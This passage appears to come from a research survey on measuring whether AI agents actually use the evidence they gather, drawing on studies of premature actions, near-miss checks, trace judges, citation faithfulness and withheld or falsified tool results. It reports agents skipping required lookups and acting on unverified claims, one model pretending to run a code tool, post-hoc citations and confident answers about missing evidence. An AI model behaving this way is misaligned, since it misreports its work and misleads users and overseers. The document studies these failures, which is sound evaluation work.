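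An agent can fail exact scoring for reasons that have little to do with missing evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 5 fully investigated a request to backdate a refund and correctly issued no refund, but failed because it labelled the outcome "block" when the correct label was "defer". The rate of premature action is therefore a more useful measure of workflow fidelity than the overall success rate.

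### Removing a record that the decision needs

Lin and colleagues also changed the evidence in 43 of the single-action cases, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its associated harness. When they made one decisive record unavailable, the share of runs in which the agent acted fell by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points. In 22 of these cases they also tried altering a field so that the action was no longer allowed, and the share fell by 54.5 to 70.0 points. These drops are evidence that the agents relied on the records, and an audit of the original runs could not have provided that evidence.

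The agents nevertheless acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs in which the record was missing. In 65 of the 66 runs where the agent acted without the record, it had called the tool that should have returned it. Lin and colleagues caution that this does not show that the agent had noticed the record was missing before it acted.

They then left the record missing and varied what else the agent received. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent submitted the action, out of 43 unless stated otherwise. The counts for the available record follow from the paper's paired results.

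| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record available | 41 of 42 | 36 | 42 |
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Missing, with a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Missing, with the relevant tool responses presented to the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Missing, with the requester saying that somebody had checked it | 6 | 10 | 6 |

In the last row, the requester told the agent that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. Agents acted much less often after hearing this, in all three configurations. That is odd, because an agent that believed the claim should have been more willing to act, and one that ignored it should have acted as often as before. The agents were not simply responding to any reminder to be careful, since an explicit warning about missing evidence had no clear effect.

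The claim may have reduced action because it conflicted with what the agent found. An agent that is told a record is satisfactory and then can't find it may suspect a mistake or attempted manipulation. The claim may instead have drawn the agent's attention to that record. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the requester made the claim only when the record was missing. If the claim also reduced action when the record was available, that would suggest the agent is generally suspicious of people who vouch for things.

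Removing the record prevented 19, 16 and 19 actions in the three configurations, and adding the requester's claim prevented a further 17, 10 and 17. The claim's own effect was therefore slightly smaller than that of the missing record. Lin and colleagues write that agents respond more to the claim than to absent evidence alone, which is true in the sense that the two together reduced action more than the absence did.

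### Right outcomes without the required checks

Agents in other settings readily accept a person's word, at least when they haven't looked for the record themselves. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) describe a patient who books a clinic appointment and mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. They report that virtually every agent charged the Gold price without looking up the membership. If the patient is telling the truth, the booking is correct and counts as a success on an ordinary benchmark. They call this a near-miss because the same behaviour would give a discount to anyone who lied.

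Rabinovich and colleagues measured near-misses in a simulated airline service, using a method that doesn't need a handwritten list of facts for every task. ToolGuard, an earlier system, converts a company's written policy into small programs that check an action before it runs. For a cancellation, such a program might fetch the reservation and check whether the customer made it in the last 24 hours. They run the program on a finished conversation. For each piece of data the program uses, they search the agent's earlier tool results for that data or an equivalent source. If they find neither, the agent acted without that data.

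Each of six models handled 200 simulated conversations. Near-misses occurred in 8.4% to 17.3% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a booking or another record. The check agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was available. When changing flights, some also relied on the payment method in the original reservation without confirming that it was still valid.

The paper presents these figures as rates among successful runs, but the denominators appear to include failed runs. Qwen2.5-72b tried to change records in 144 runs, although only about 78 of its 200 runs succeeded. Since a near-miss is by definition a successful run, the rate among successful runs must be higher than reported. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within company policy, counted individual changes in successful runs. For a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, 25.4%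 of the changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in a set of retail tasks lacked at least one required lookup. The two studies count different things, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both suggest that agents often reach the correct final state despite skipping a required check.

The reported rate of near-misses also depends on the detector. Rabinovich and colleagues tested several versions on about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels perfectly, finding near-misses in 7% of runs. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but it raised so many false alarms that the apparent rate was 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. The team used Claude's code for its main results. However, they chose it using the same labelled runs, which contained fewer than 30 near-misses, so it may not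 be as accurate on other policies.

Forshaw found that tool design can determine whether an agent gathers evidence. His benchmark, FACADE, scores a task's outcome separately from whether the agent obtained the information needed to justify its action. Changing one tool's name and description switched agents from "fully exploitable" to "fully compliant". The effect appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though its size varied.

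The harness can have a similar influence. In SafeActBench, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of all single-action cases in ZCode and in 29% in the shared harness. Its overall failure rate barely changed, because it took no action in 37% of cases in the shared harness, compared with 1% in ZCode. An audit result therefore applies to a model together with its tools and harness, and may be out of date if any of them changes.

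### Tool logs and unread passages

Some audits check only whether the agent called the relevant tools. After finding the model that never opened its datasheet, Ye and Lin wrote two rules for flagging correct extractions. One flags a run in which the agent never navigated the document. The other flags a run in which it navigated but never used text search or table extraction, the tools it would need for a second look. The rules flagged none of 207 correct extractions from ordinary runs and all 50 planted faults. Ye and Lin note that the second result was guaranteed, because they had created the faults by withholding the tools that the rules check for.

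They also tried a fault that the rules could not detect, giving the agent either empty pages or the datasheet of a different component. In 100 such runs, the agent answered only eight times, and every answer was wrong. Six came from the wrong datasheet and two from the model's memory. In each case the agent had called its tools as expected. An auditor would have to record which component each page described to catch the six, as the evidence ledger does for charges and patients.

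Search agents pose a further problem because they can see part of a source without opening it. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) gives the agent one tool that returns the five most relevant sentences of each matching passage and another that returns the full passage. The agent is told that the short extracts are no substitute for the whole passage, and the study compares runs with and without a "READ-GATE" that gives the agent corrective hints. Because the tools are separate, an auditor can tell from the trace whether the agent answered from extracts alone. This matters when an extract is accurate but incomplete. In the dose example, it might include the threshold of 30 but omit a later sentence that exempts patients on dialysis.

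Agents rarely answer difficult search questions correctly without finding the key evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions on which some agents had retrieved that evidence and others had not. The agents that retrieved it were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others, so the models could seldom answer these questions from memory. This is strong but observational evidence that retrieval matters. An agent that already partly knows the answer can write better searches, and that knowledge may also help it answer.

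*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) tested one possible remedy for missing evidence, a rule that made the agent search inside an unread paper before it could run another search or answer. Agents answered 133 of 540 questions correctly both with and without the rule. The rule often sent the agent to the wrong papers, so this result doesn't show that reading is useless. With the rule, agents made 27% more searches inside papers, but they tried to inspect the paper that held the answer on only 199 questions, compared with 191 without it.

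Many individual results also changed, even though the totals were identical. The agents answered 73 questions correctly both times, 60 only with the rule and 60 only without it. Repeating the same condition might have changed a similar number of results, so a rerun baseline would be needed to tell whether the rule affected any individual answer.

Lin and colleagues tested a more elaborate procedure for making agents document their evidence, but it did not reliably improve how the agents acted. Before acting, the agents had to list unresolved questions, choose queries to answer them, and state the evidence for each condition. On the interactive cases, exact success rose from 62.1% to 73.7% for Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code, but fell from 62.6% to 53.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

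### Traces judged by a language model

Handwritten requirements and policy programs take effort to produce and work best when the right steps are clear in advance. Having a language model judge the process from the trace takes less effort. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, a tool of this kind published by Microsoft. AgentPex extracts behavioural rules from the agent's prompts and system instructions, then uses them to evaluate traces automatically.

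*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task. For a task that involves adding up the points scored by Formula One drivers over 28 in a particular race, the questions include whether the agent searched for the race results and whether it used a code tool to add the points. The judge reads the entire trace, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The score is the share of "yes" answers, with heavier weights for important steps.

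On that task, GPT-4.1 found the right total and scored 84 out of 100, losing marks because it did the addition without the code tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but gave a wrong answer after misidentifying the drivers. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 25. It skipped the race calendar, invented the next race, and pretended to run the code tool. A judge that reads only the final answer could easily miss the faked tool run, which is why Gritta and colleagues insist on access to the full trace.

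They validated the judge by comparing its answers with human answers on 20 tasks containing 133 checklist questions. Agreement ranged from 94.1% to 99.4% across the three agents and two sets of tasks. These figures are encouraging but don't correct for chance agreement. About 83% of the checklist answers for GPT-4.1 were "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with people most of the time on that agent.

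A more basic difficulty arises when the judge is asked about reliance, because a person reading the trace can confirm that the agent ran the kidney calculator but not that the result influenced the dose. If a judge and a human annotator both answer "yes", they may be agreeing only that the recommended dose fits the result. To validate the judge's score as a measure of reliance, an evaluator would have to compare it with the results of interventions and check that the agent's decisions change more often in the runs that the judge scores highly.

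### What a trace can show about use

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their audit shows what information was available and what the agent did, but not what the model relied on. All three histories in the dose example would pass the audit.

An auditor needs a complete trace even to establish that the agent never saw a piece of evidence. The evidence might have appeared in the system instructions, an uploaded file or notes saved from an earlier session. If the harness did not log those, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent had acted without the evidence.

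Some traces show that an agent failed to follow evidence it had seen. In a SafeActBench case about submitting a bibliography, GPT-5.6 Sol gathered all the required evidence, including a record that gave the bibliography's identifier as "cites_filtered_v3". It then submitted "cset_filtered_61" instead.

A trace can also come close to proving use when a result contains something the agent could hardly have guessed. In a healthcare case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to send a specimen to a laboratory in five steps. The first four steps each returned an identifier that the next step required, and the agent passed each one on correctly, so those tool results must have shaped the later calls. But passing them on shows only where the identifiers came from. The agent might have sent the specimen regardless of what the patient's records contained. The use of the kidney result of 28 is harder still to trace,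 because a dose does not include the number that led to it.

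## Citations: whether a source supports the claim and whether it was used

A citation seems to link a claim directly to the evidence behind it, which a trace does not do. An evaluator can test whether the source supports the claim by comparing the two, and whether the agent relied on the source by changing the cited text and seeing if the claim changes. Most citation scores measure support, which can be done without running the agent again.

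### How evaluators score support

The usual score is the share of checkable claims that the cited sources support:

support score = supported claims / checkable claims

To measure how well an answer's citations support its claims, an evaluator splits the answer into claims, sets aside those that need no citation, pairs each remaining claim with the passage it cites, and asks a judge whether the passage supports the claim. The judge may be a person, a language model, or an entailment model, a smaller model trained to predict whether one text follows from another.

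The score depends on which sentences the evaluator counts. Suppose the agent in the dose example writes one introductory sentence and four claims, and the sources support three of them. The score is 3/4 = 0.75. If the evaluator treats the introduction as a claim without a source, the score falls to 3/5 = 0.6. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of research systems in which several agents search and write together, leaves this decision to a language model. The study exempts an introductory sentence only if the rest of the answer fully covers the same information.

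Splitting an answer into claims is also difficult. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system asked how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. It attached citations to "novel" and "the choice" but not to "three months", the answer. Its average score across citations could be high even though the one fact the user wanted had no citation. For this reason, some evaluators report both citation precision, the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall, the share of statements with a correct citation.

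A yes-or-no verdict can hide partial support. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how the presentation of documents affects which ones a system cites, gives its judge five labels: supports, partial, does not support, contradicts and unclear. A passage is labeled "supports" only if it justifies the whole claim, including any important qualifications, and the judge must copy a short quotation as proof. For example, a guideline that exempts patients on dialysis from its threshold only partly supports the claim that every patient under 30 needs the lower dose.

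Automatic judges can miss even a plain contradiction. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a value such as a date with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, then asked the model the same question again. In 35 answers, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still gave the original value and cited passages that no longer contained it. An entailment model could not tell these answers from ones that followed the passages, and its average support score was higher for the contradicted answers (0.329 against 0.214).

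The low average for claims whose sources did contain the value suggests that this failure occurred because the entailment model was poor at the task. Three other entailment models did no better. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the way models cite. A model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes a support check. That is a good argument about ordinary use, where the passages are intact, but here the altered passages no longer agreed with the answers, and a competent judge would have caught all 35.

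When several agents work together, the evaluator must also decide which text counts as the source. In one case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a research agent wrote a note that cited a report on pension funds for figures the report did not support. A second agent accurately copied the figures and the citation from the note into the final answer, so only comparing the note with the original report revealed the mistake.

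A judge given only the claim and the passage also cannot detect that a source is out of date, for instance when the hospital has replaced its guideline. For this reason, *DREAM* (2026), a framework for evaluating research agents, gives the evaluator its own tools.

### CiteVQA: pointing to the right place in a document

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer a question about a long document and point to the evidence. The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average about 41 pages. The model has to give the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure it cites.

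A language model rates the answer from 0 to 5, and separately rates how well the cited boxes support it. The benchmark also records recall, the share of the essential pieces of evidence that the model's boxes match closely enough. A question counts towards "Strict Attributed Accuracy" if:

answer rating ≥ 4 and (support rating ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers but only 59.0 for strict accuracy. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the highest strict accuracy, at 76.0, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 22.5.

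The gap between 87.1 and 59.0 overstates how often GPT-5.4 gave a right answer with a wrong citation, because 87.1 is an average rating rescaled to 100 and 59.0 is the percentage of questions that met the condition above. A model rated 4 out of 5 on every answer would score 80 on the first measure, even though every answer would be good enough for the second.

The breakdown of failures gives a better estimate. Across models, 34.8% to 51.7% of failures on the strict measure were good answers that cited the wrong page or the wrong part of the page. Badly drawn boxes accounted for only 1% to 5%. If GPT-5.4 falls within the first range, it gave a good answer but cited the wrong place on about 14% to 21% of all questions, which is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on the citations.

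Some of the gap between models comes from image quality. Many open models received smaller page images than the leading commercial ones did. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its strict accuracy from 22.5 to 11.8. They also compared the automatic judge with human experts on 200 samples, and the average ratings differed by at most 0.16 points out of 5. The close averages are reassuring, but they don't show that the judge and the experts agreed on individual answers.

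CiteVQA measures whether a model cites the right place, but not whether it relies on the evidence there. A similar test to one for reliance was used only in building the benchmark. To find the essential evidence, CiteVQA covered each piece in turn and checked whether a strong model could still answer. It did not cover evidence for the 20 models it evaluated.

A model can use the right part of a document and still cite the wrong part. One question asked for the hourly rates of two roles over five optional years of a contract. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, but the box it drew to cite its source was around a different pricing table, which listed one of the rates as $145 instead of $170. The model is very unlikely to have guessed all ten rates, so it almost certainly read the right table.

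### NIST's citation probes

Support checks can also run while an agent is still working. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses automated checks called probes to test each citation in a research report.

In NIST's *Demo Codebase for agentic-research-measurement-probes* (2026), the user supplies a question and a collection of trusted documents. The system checks every chunk of those documents for relevance and writes a report with footnotes. Three probes run after the system finishes each section. Each probe gives a language model the claim, the cited source and a set of criteria, and the model returns a verdict with its reasons. The system stores these results with the report as an audit trail.

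The faithfulness probe checks whether the source supports the claim without contradicting it. The completeness probe checks for cherry-picking. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), a webinar presentation, gives a report that turns "suggests" into "proves" as one example of a failure. The sufficiency probe checks whether the source is strong enough for the claim, which it would not be if the report generalised from a narrow finding.

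These three probes cover more than an ordinary support score, but they don't test whether the source was used. They compare the claim with its source without changing the source to see whether the claim changes. The term "faithfulness" can mislead here because NIST uses it for what Wallat and colleagues call correctness.

In the webinar's example, the model gpt-oss-120b wrote a report on in-memory computing that cited an introductory computer science textbook. The model probably saw many descriptions of the subject in training. If it wrote the report from memory and then attached suitable passages from the textbook, the citations could still pass all three probes. NIST's system would be convenient for testing this because its documents are stored locally and an evaluator could edit a passage and generate the report again.

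NIST also plans to let the agent correct problems that the probes detect. If a citation fails, the agent could revise the claim to fit the source, or keep the claim and look for a source that fits it better. The second option is post-rationalization, but it would raise the support score just as well.

### The planting experiment

Wallat and colleagues gave the first clear account of how a correct citation can be unfaithful. They define a citation as faithful only if the cited document both supports the answer and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a system asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if the system already had the answer and then looked for a document to support it, rather than taking the answer from the document.

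They could not observe this process directly, so they tested a likely consequence. If a model chooses citations by matching words, copying a few words of its answer into an unrelated document might make the model cite that document.

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from documents. The model received questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with five retrieved passages for each. After it answered, the researchers appended a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens, to another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document.

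These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of answers in which the original phrase reappeared. If the other answers count as not following the planted words, the 57% falls to between 36% and 40%. The rates may also be higher because Command R+ first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them, which may encourage a model to attach sources after the fact.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control run, so the researchers could not tell how often the model would have cited the same document if they had planted nothing in it.

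### What the control changed

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a control. They ran the model on the altered passages and again on the same passages without the planted words, then subtracted one citation rate from the other:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers then copied the four consecutive words with the most letters from each sentence into a passage that the sentence had not cited.

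In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The control mattered most when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited these passages 100% of the time without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. The rate of 79% to 90% with the planted words is therefore not good evidence of frequent post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the planted phrase itself, which should reduce this problem. When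 Khan and Bhuyan did the same, the attributable rates were 11% to 20%.

For relevant passages that the answer had not cited, the control rate was zero by design. Removing the planted words restored the original input, and the model chose its words without randomness, so it gave the original answer again. For passages taken from a different question, the control rate was 0.2%. The control therefore did not change the main finding, and the rates must be lower than in the earlier experiment because of other differences, such as the model, the prompt and the scoring.

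The table gives the attributable rates, as percentages, for relevant but uncited passages. NQ stands for Natural Questions. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages. The baseline is the original Qwen model, and the other three models are search agents trained from it by reinforcement learning.

| Model | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
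| Baseline | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the baseline results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. That ratio fits NQ and HAGRID, but pooling all three datasets gives 145 of 1,123 citations (12.9%), which is closer to one in eight.

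R-Search, the agent that did slightly worse than the baseline, had a higher rate on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 percentage points. The other two agents did not differ significantly from the baseline on any dataset. The lack of improvement makes sense because the training reward depended mainly on the final answer and never on the citation.

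The experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, which on the Wikipedia-based datasets would mean eliminating about half or more of the unfaithful citations. On RAGTruth, the baseline rate was only 2.9%, so an improvement of that size was impossible. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searches so that every model saw the same passages. This made the comparison fairer, but the agents may cite differently when they choose their own sources.

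### What a moved citation shows

A model that cites a passage with planted words is not obviously being unfaithful. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain words from the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check by hand how often it applies.

The planting test also measures how the model chooses a citation, which may be separate from how it chose the answer. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then cited the cartoon because the words matched. It would then have relied on a retrieved source but cited the wrong one. Another model might answer from memory, then cite the passage that best supports the answer and ignore any planted words, so it would pass the test without relying on any passage. The rates in the table could therefore be higher or lower than the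 share of answers that came from memory.

Abbas and colleagues tested the answers more directly with their false values. A model that repeated the false value had followed the passages, while one that repeated the original value had answered from memory. Of the answers they could classify, 1.2% came from memory for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Citations did little to identify these answers. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for the other answers.

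The rates depend on how plausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, moving a date by 2 to 5 years produced a memory rate of 4.6%, while moving it by 120 to 200 years produced 16.3%. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage and reasonably disbelieved it, so the higher figure partly measures good judgement. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value, gave the one it remembered and objected to the source. An early version of the test left the original values in the passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. An evaluator who misses one copy of a value can mistake the model's use of that copy for memory, as with the duplicated facts that Yuan and colleagues studied.

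Removing documents can also reveal a mismatch between citations and influence. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were both American, and cited only the two expected articles. Removing the ten retrieved documents one at a time showed that one of the cited articles had little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is a single case, and a change in the citations alone counted as influence, so the result doesn't show that the seven uncited documents determined the answer.

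### Two citations that pass only one check

Suppose the hospital's guideline lowers the dose from 100 mg to 50 mg a day when the kidney result is under 30. The agent writes, "Give 50 mg a day, because the result is 28", and cites the guideline. The cited passage contains both the threshold and the dose, so the citation passes the support check.

The evaluator now lowers the guideline's threshold to 20, so this patient should get 100 mg. The agent recommended 50 mg in 18 of 20 runs with the original guideline, and still recommends it in 17 of 20 with the altered one (all the numbers are invented). The threshold's effect is 18/20 − 17/20 = 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from chance, so the citation fails the use check. A support check on the altered runs would catch the mismatch, but the doctor sees only the original run.

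An agent can also use a source that doesn't support its claim. For example, a guideline might recommend 50 mg every other day, but the agent cites it and writes "50 mg every day". The citation fails the support check because the passage contradicts the recommendation. When the evaluator changes the guideline's dose to 25 mg every other day, the agent recommends 25 mg every day in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 0 of 20 with the original, so the effect is 18/20 − 0/20 = 0.9. The agent relied heavily on the guideline for the amount but misread how often to give it, so it recommended twice the intended dose.

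### Whether support is enough for the reader

A doctor who opens the guideline and finds the recommended dose there has good reason to accept it, however the agent arrived at it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on research agents, similarly calls for explicit links between claims and evidence that people can check with little effort, and argues that a record of the agent's actions is not enough.

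This view seems right when one authoritative source settles the claim and somebody checks it. The check for support should also come first, because a citation that doesn't back its claim is of little use to a reader even if the agent relied on it.

A supporting citation is much less informative when the evidence is mixed and the agent chooses what to cite. Suppose ten independent studies have tested a treatment, and each has an 80% chance of a positive result if the treatment works and a 10% chance if it doesn't (these numbers are also invented). When the agent picks one study without knowing its result, that result is 8 times as likely to be positive if the treatment works as if it doesn't (0.8/0.1).

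Suppose instead that the agent has already decided that the treatment works and searches until it finds a positive study. If the treatment works, it will almost certainly find one. If the treatment doesn't work, it will still find one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The citation is therefore only about 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. The reader sees the same study in both situations, and it supports the claim equally well, but it is much weaker evidence when the agent has searched until it found a positive study.

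It would help if a test of support also required the answer to account for the negative studies. An evaluator could check this by comparing the conclusion with everything the agent retrieved. NIST's completeness probe would not be enough, because it checks for cherry-picking within a cited source and does not cover the sources the agent left out. Even the wider comparison would miss studies the agent never retrieved, and some search agents search mainly to confirm what they already know.

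The argument also depends on somebody opening the source. Reviewers may check only some citations, and an agent that acts on its own conclusions may have no reviewer. An automatic judge could read the sources instead, but it would have to detect contradictions better than the entailment models that Abbas and colleagues tested.

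## Experiments that withhold or alter search and tool results

The harness delivers every search result and tool output to the model, so an evaluator can remove or edit any of them before the model sees it, not just cited passages. Researchers have withheld evidence, replaced it with errors and delivered it in a different form. They have also asked agents for an answer immediately before and after a result arrives. The findings seem to conflict, because agents often make no visible use of good evidence they have found but also repeat false tool results on questions they can answer correctly without any tool.

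### Withholding the evidence

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked whether search agents discover answers on the web or use it to confirm what they already suspect. They tested six models on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require long web searches. The models answered first without tools, then with search over a fixed library from which the researchers had removed every document supporting the correct answer. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

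| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. The paper elsewhere gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a no-tools score of 20.4 on BrowseComp, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same questions. But a discrepancy of that size cannot explain MiniMax M2.5's fall from 44.5% to 8.0%. The model must have been able to answer many of these questions from memory and then failed to answer them after searching.

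Fan and colleagues argue that a robust agent would discount uninformative results and keep its plausible answer. That would raise the score, but a user such as a doctor may prefer an agent that withdraws a guess when it finds no support. The score counts a refusal to answer as a wrong answer, so it does not show how many agents were misled and how many became cautious.

The researchers also found that, when the supporting documents were available, the key information in more than half of the agents' queries had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. They counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, the four models they report used the evidence after 24.7% to 32.2% of the searches that returned it.

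Removing the documents does a lot of damage even though agents use them less than a third of the time, partly because the rate counts retrievals and an answer may depend on only one of them. If an agent retrieves supporting evidence six times and uses it twice, its rate is 33%, but those two uses may have determined the answer.

Search can also determine whether the agent keeps an answer it already had in mind. Suppose an agent suspects that the answer is a particular university and searches for its name. If it finds a page that fits, it gives that answer, and if it finds nothing, it moves on to another candidate. The researchers replaced such pages with hard negatives, which could also suggest wrong candidates and use up the agent's limited number of steps.

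The low rate of visible use is therefore compatible with strong reliance on search. Visible use is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because an agent can mention evidence that doesn't affect its answer or be influenced by evidence it never mentions. Searching the same library with and without the supporting documents would give a better estimate of their effect, but the paper's figures allow only a rough comparison. With ordinary tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73.0% of BrowseComp questions at least once in four attempts, compared with 8.0% in the library without supporting documents. The first figure appears to come from searching the live web, so some of the difference may be due to the change from the web to the library.

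Evaluators cannot delete a model's memory, so Fan and colleagues also limited its usefulness by building a benchmark of 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, average accuracy ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4 across the 11 models, so nearly all of those correct answers must have depended on search.

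The same models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. Fan and colleagues say scores typically fell by 25 to 40 points on the new questions, but the falls in their results range from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0. The new questions don't seem to be harder to research, since human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Memory therefore probably accounts for much of the fall, and for more of it in some models than in others.

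### Missing images and hidden facts

A model may also answer confidently when its evidence is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a test in which the company removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Later models did not all keep this improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) separates prompts that demand a strict answer format, such as a single integer, from more lenient ones. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about 34% of the time with either kind of prompt. GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time with strict prompts and 54% with lenient ones. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put the formatting instruction ahead of admitting it could not answer. This fits the 35-point gap between strict and lenient prompts, but it doesn't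 explain why GPT-5.2 still did worse than GPT-5.1 on the lenient ones.

OpenAI also gave the models questions that required browsing and made every browser call return an error. The measured deception rates were 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2, lower than in the missing-image test. This may be because an error message is a clear sign that something has gone wrong, but the two tests also use different questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes deception checks on prompts representative of ordinary use, so its results are not comparable with these rates.

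Accuracy can also depend on what the evaluator tells the model about the missing evidence. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which GPT-5.1 answered questions about images it had not received. The model scored higher when nothing indicated that an image was missing than when the researchers told it to guess.

None of these tests shows that a model ignores an image when it has one, because they don't compare its answers with and without the image.

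*Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with agents that answer from a log of past events. The study gave a Qwen model 160 questions with the complete log, with one decisive outcome replaced by the word "WITHHELD", and, as a control, with one irrelevant outcome replaced in the same way. The model responded appropriately to 111 questions with the complete log and to 112 with the irrelevant outcome hidden, so the marker itself did little harm.

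When the decisive outcome was missing, the log no longer determined the answer, so the model should have declined to give one. It did so appropriately only once, but in 72 cases its response matched the hidden answer. These matches were probably guesses, because the missing outcome had two possible values that led to different answers, and choosing between them at random would be right about half the time. Measuring only accuracy could therefore wrongly suggest that the model can often manage without the evidence.

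An agent with tools may recover withheld information from another source. Lin and colleagues removed a whole decisive record in some SafeActBench runs, and their agents still acted in about half of them. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) describes a more precise method, in which the evaluator suppresses a single fact in every ordinary tool response for the whole run. The agent cannot recover the fact by rereading the same record, but it still has the other details it needs to act, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. If it stops, the evaluator can be more confident that it did so because of the missing fact rather than an inability to complete the payment.

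### Replacing a result with a false one

An agent that makes the same decision with or without a tool's result may still change its decision when the result supports a different one. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this with 14 models and three kinds of tool. The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search, summarised documents using reports from a second language model (a "sub-agent"), and solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code.

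The researchers let each tool run normally, then changed the part of its output relevant to the answer. For a question about the German chancellor, they rewrote the search results so that the answer was a former chancellor (Olaf Scholz), an invented person, or the number 11. For arithmetic, they multiplied or divided the result by a chosen factor and reversed its sign in half the problems. With a factor of 1.25, a correct result of 144 could become 180 or −180.

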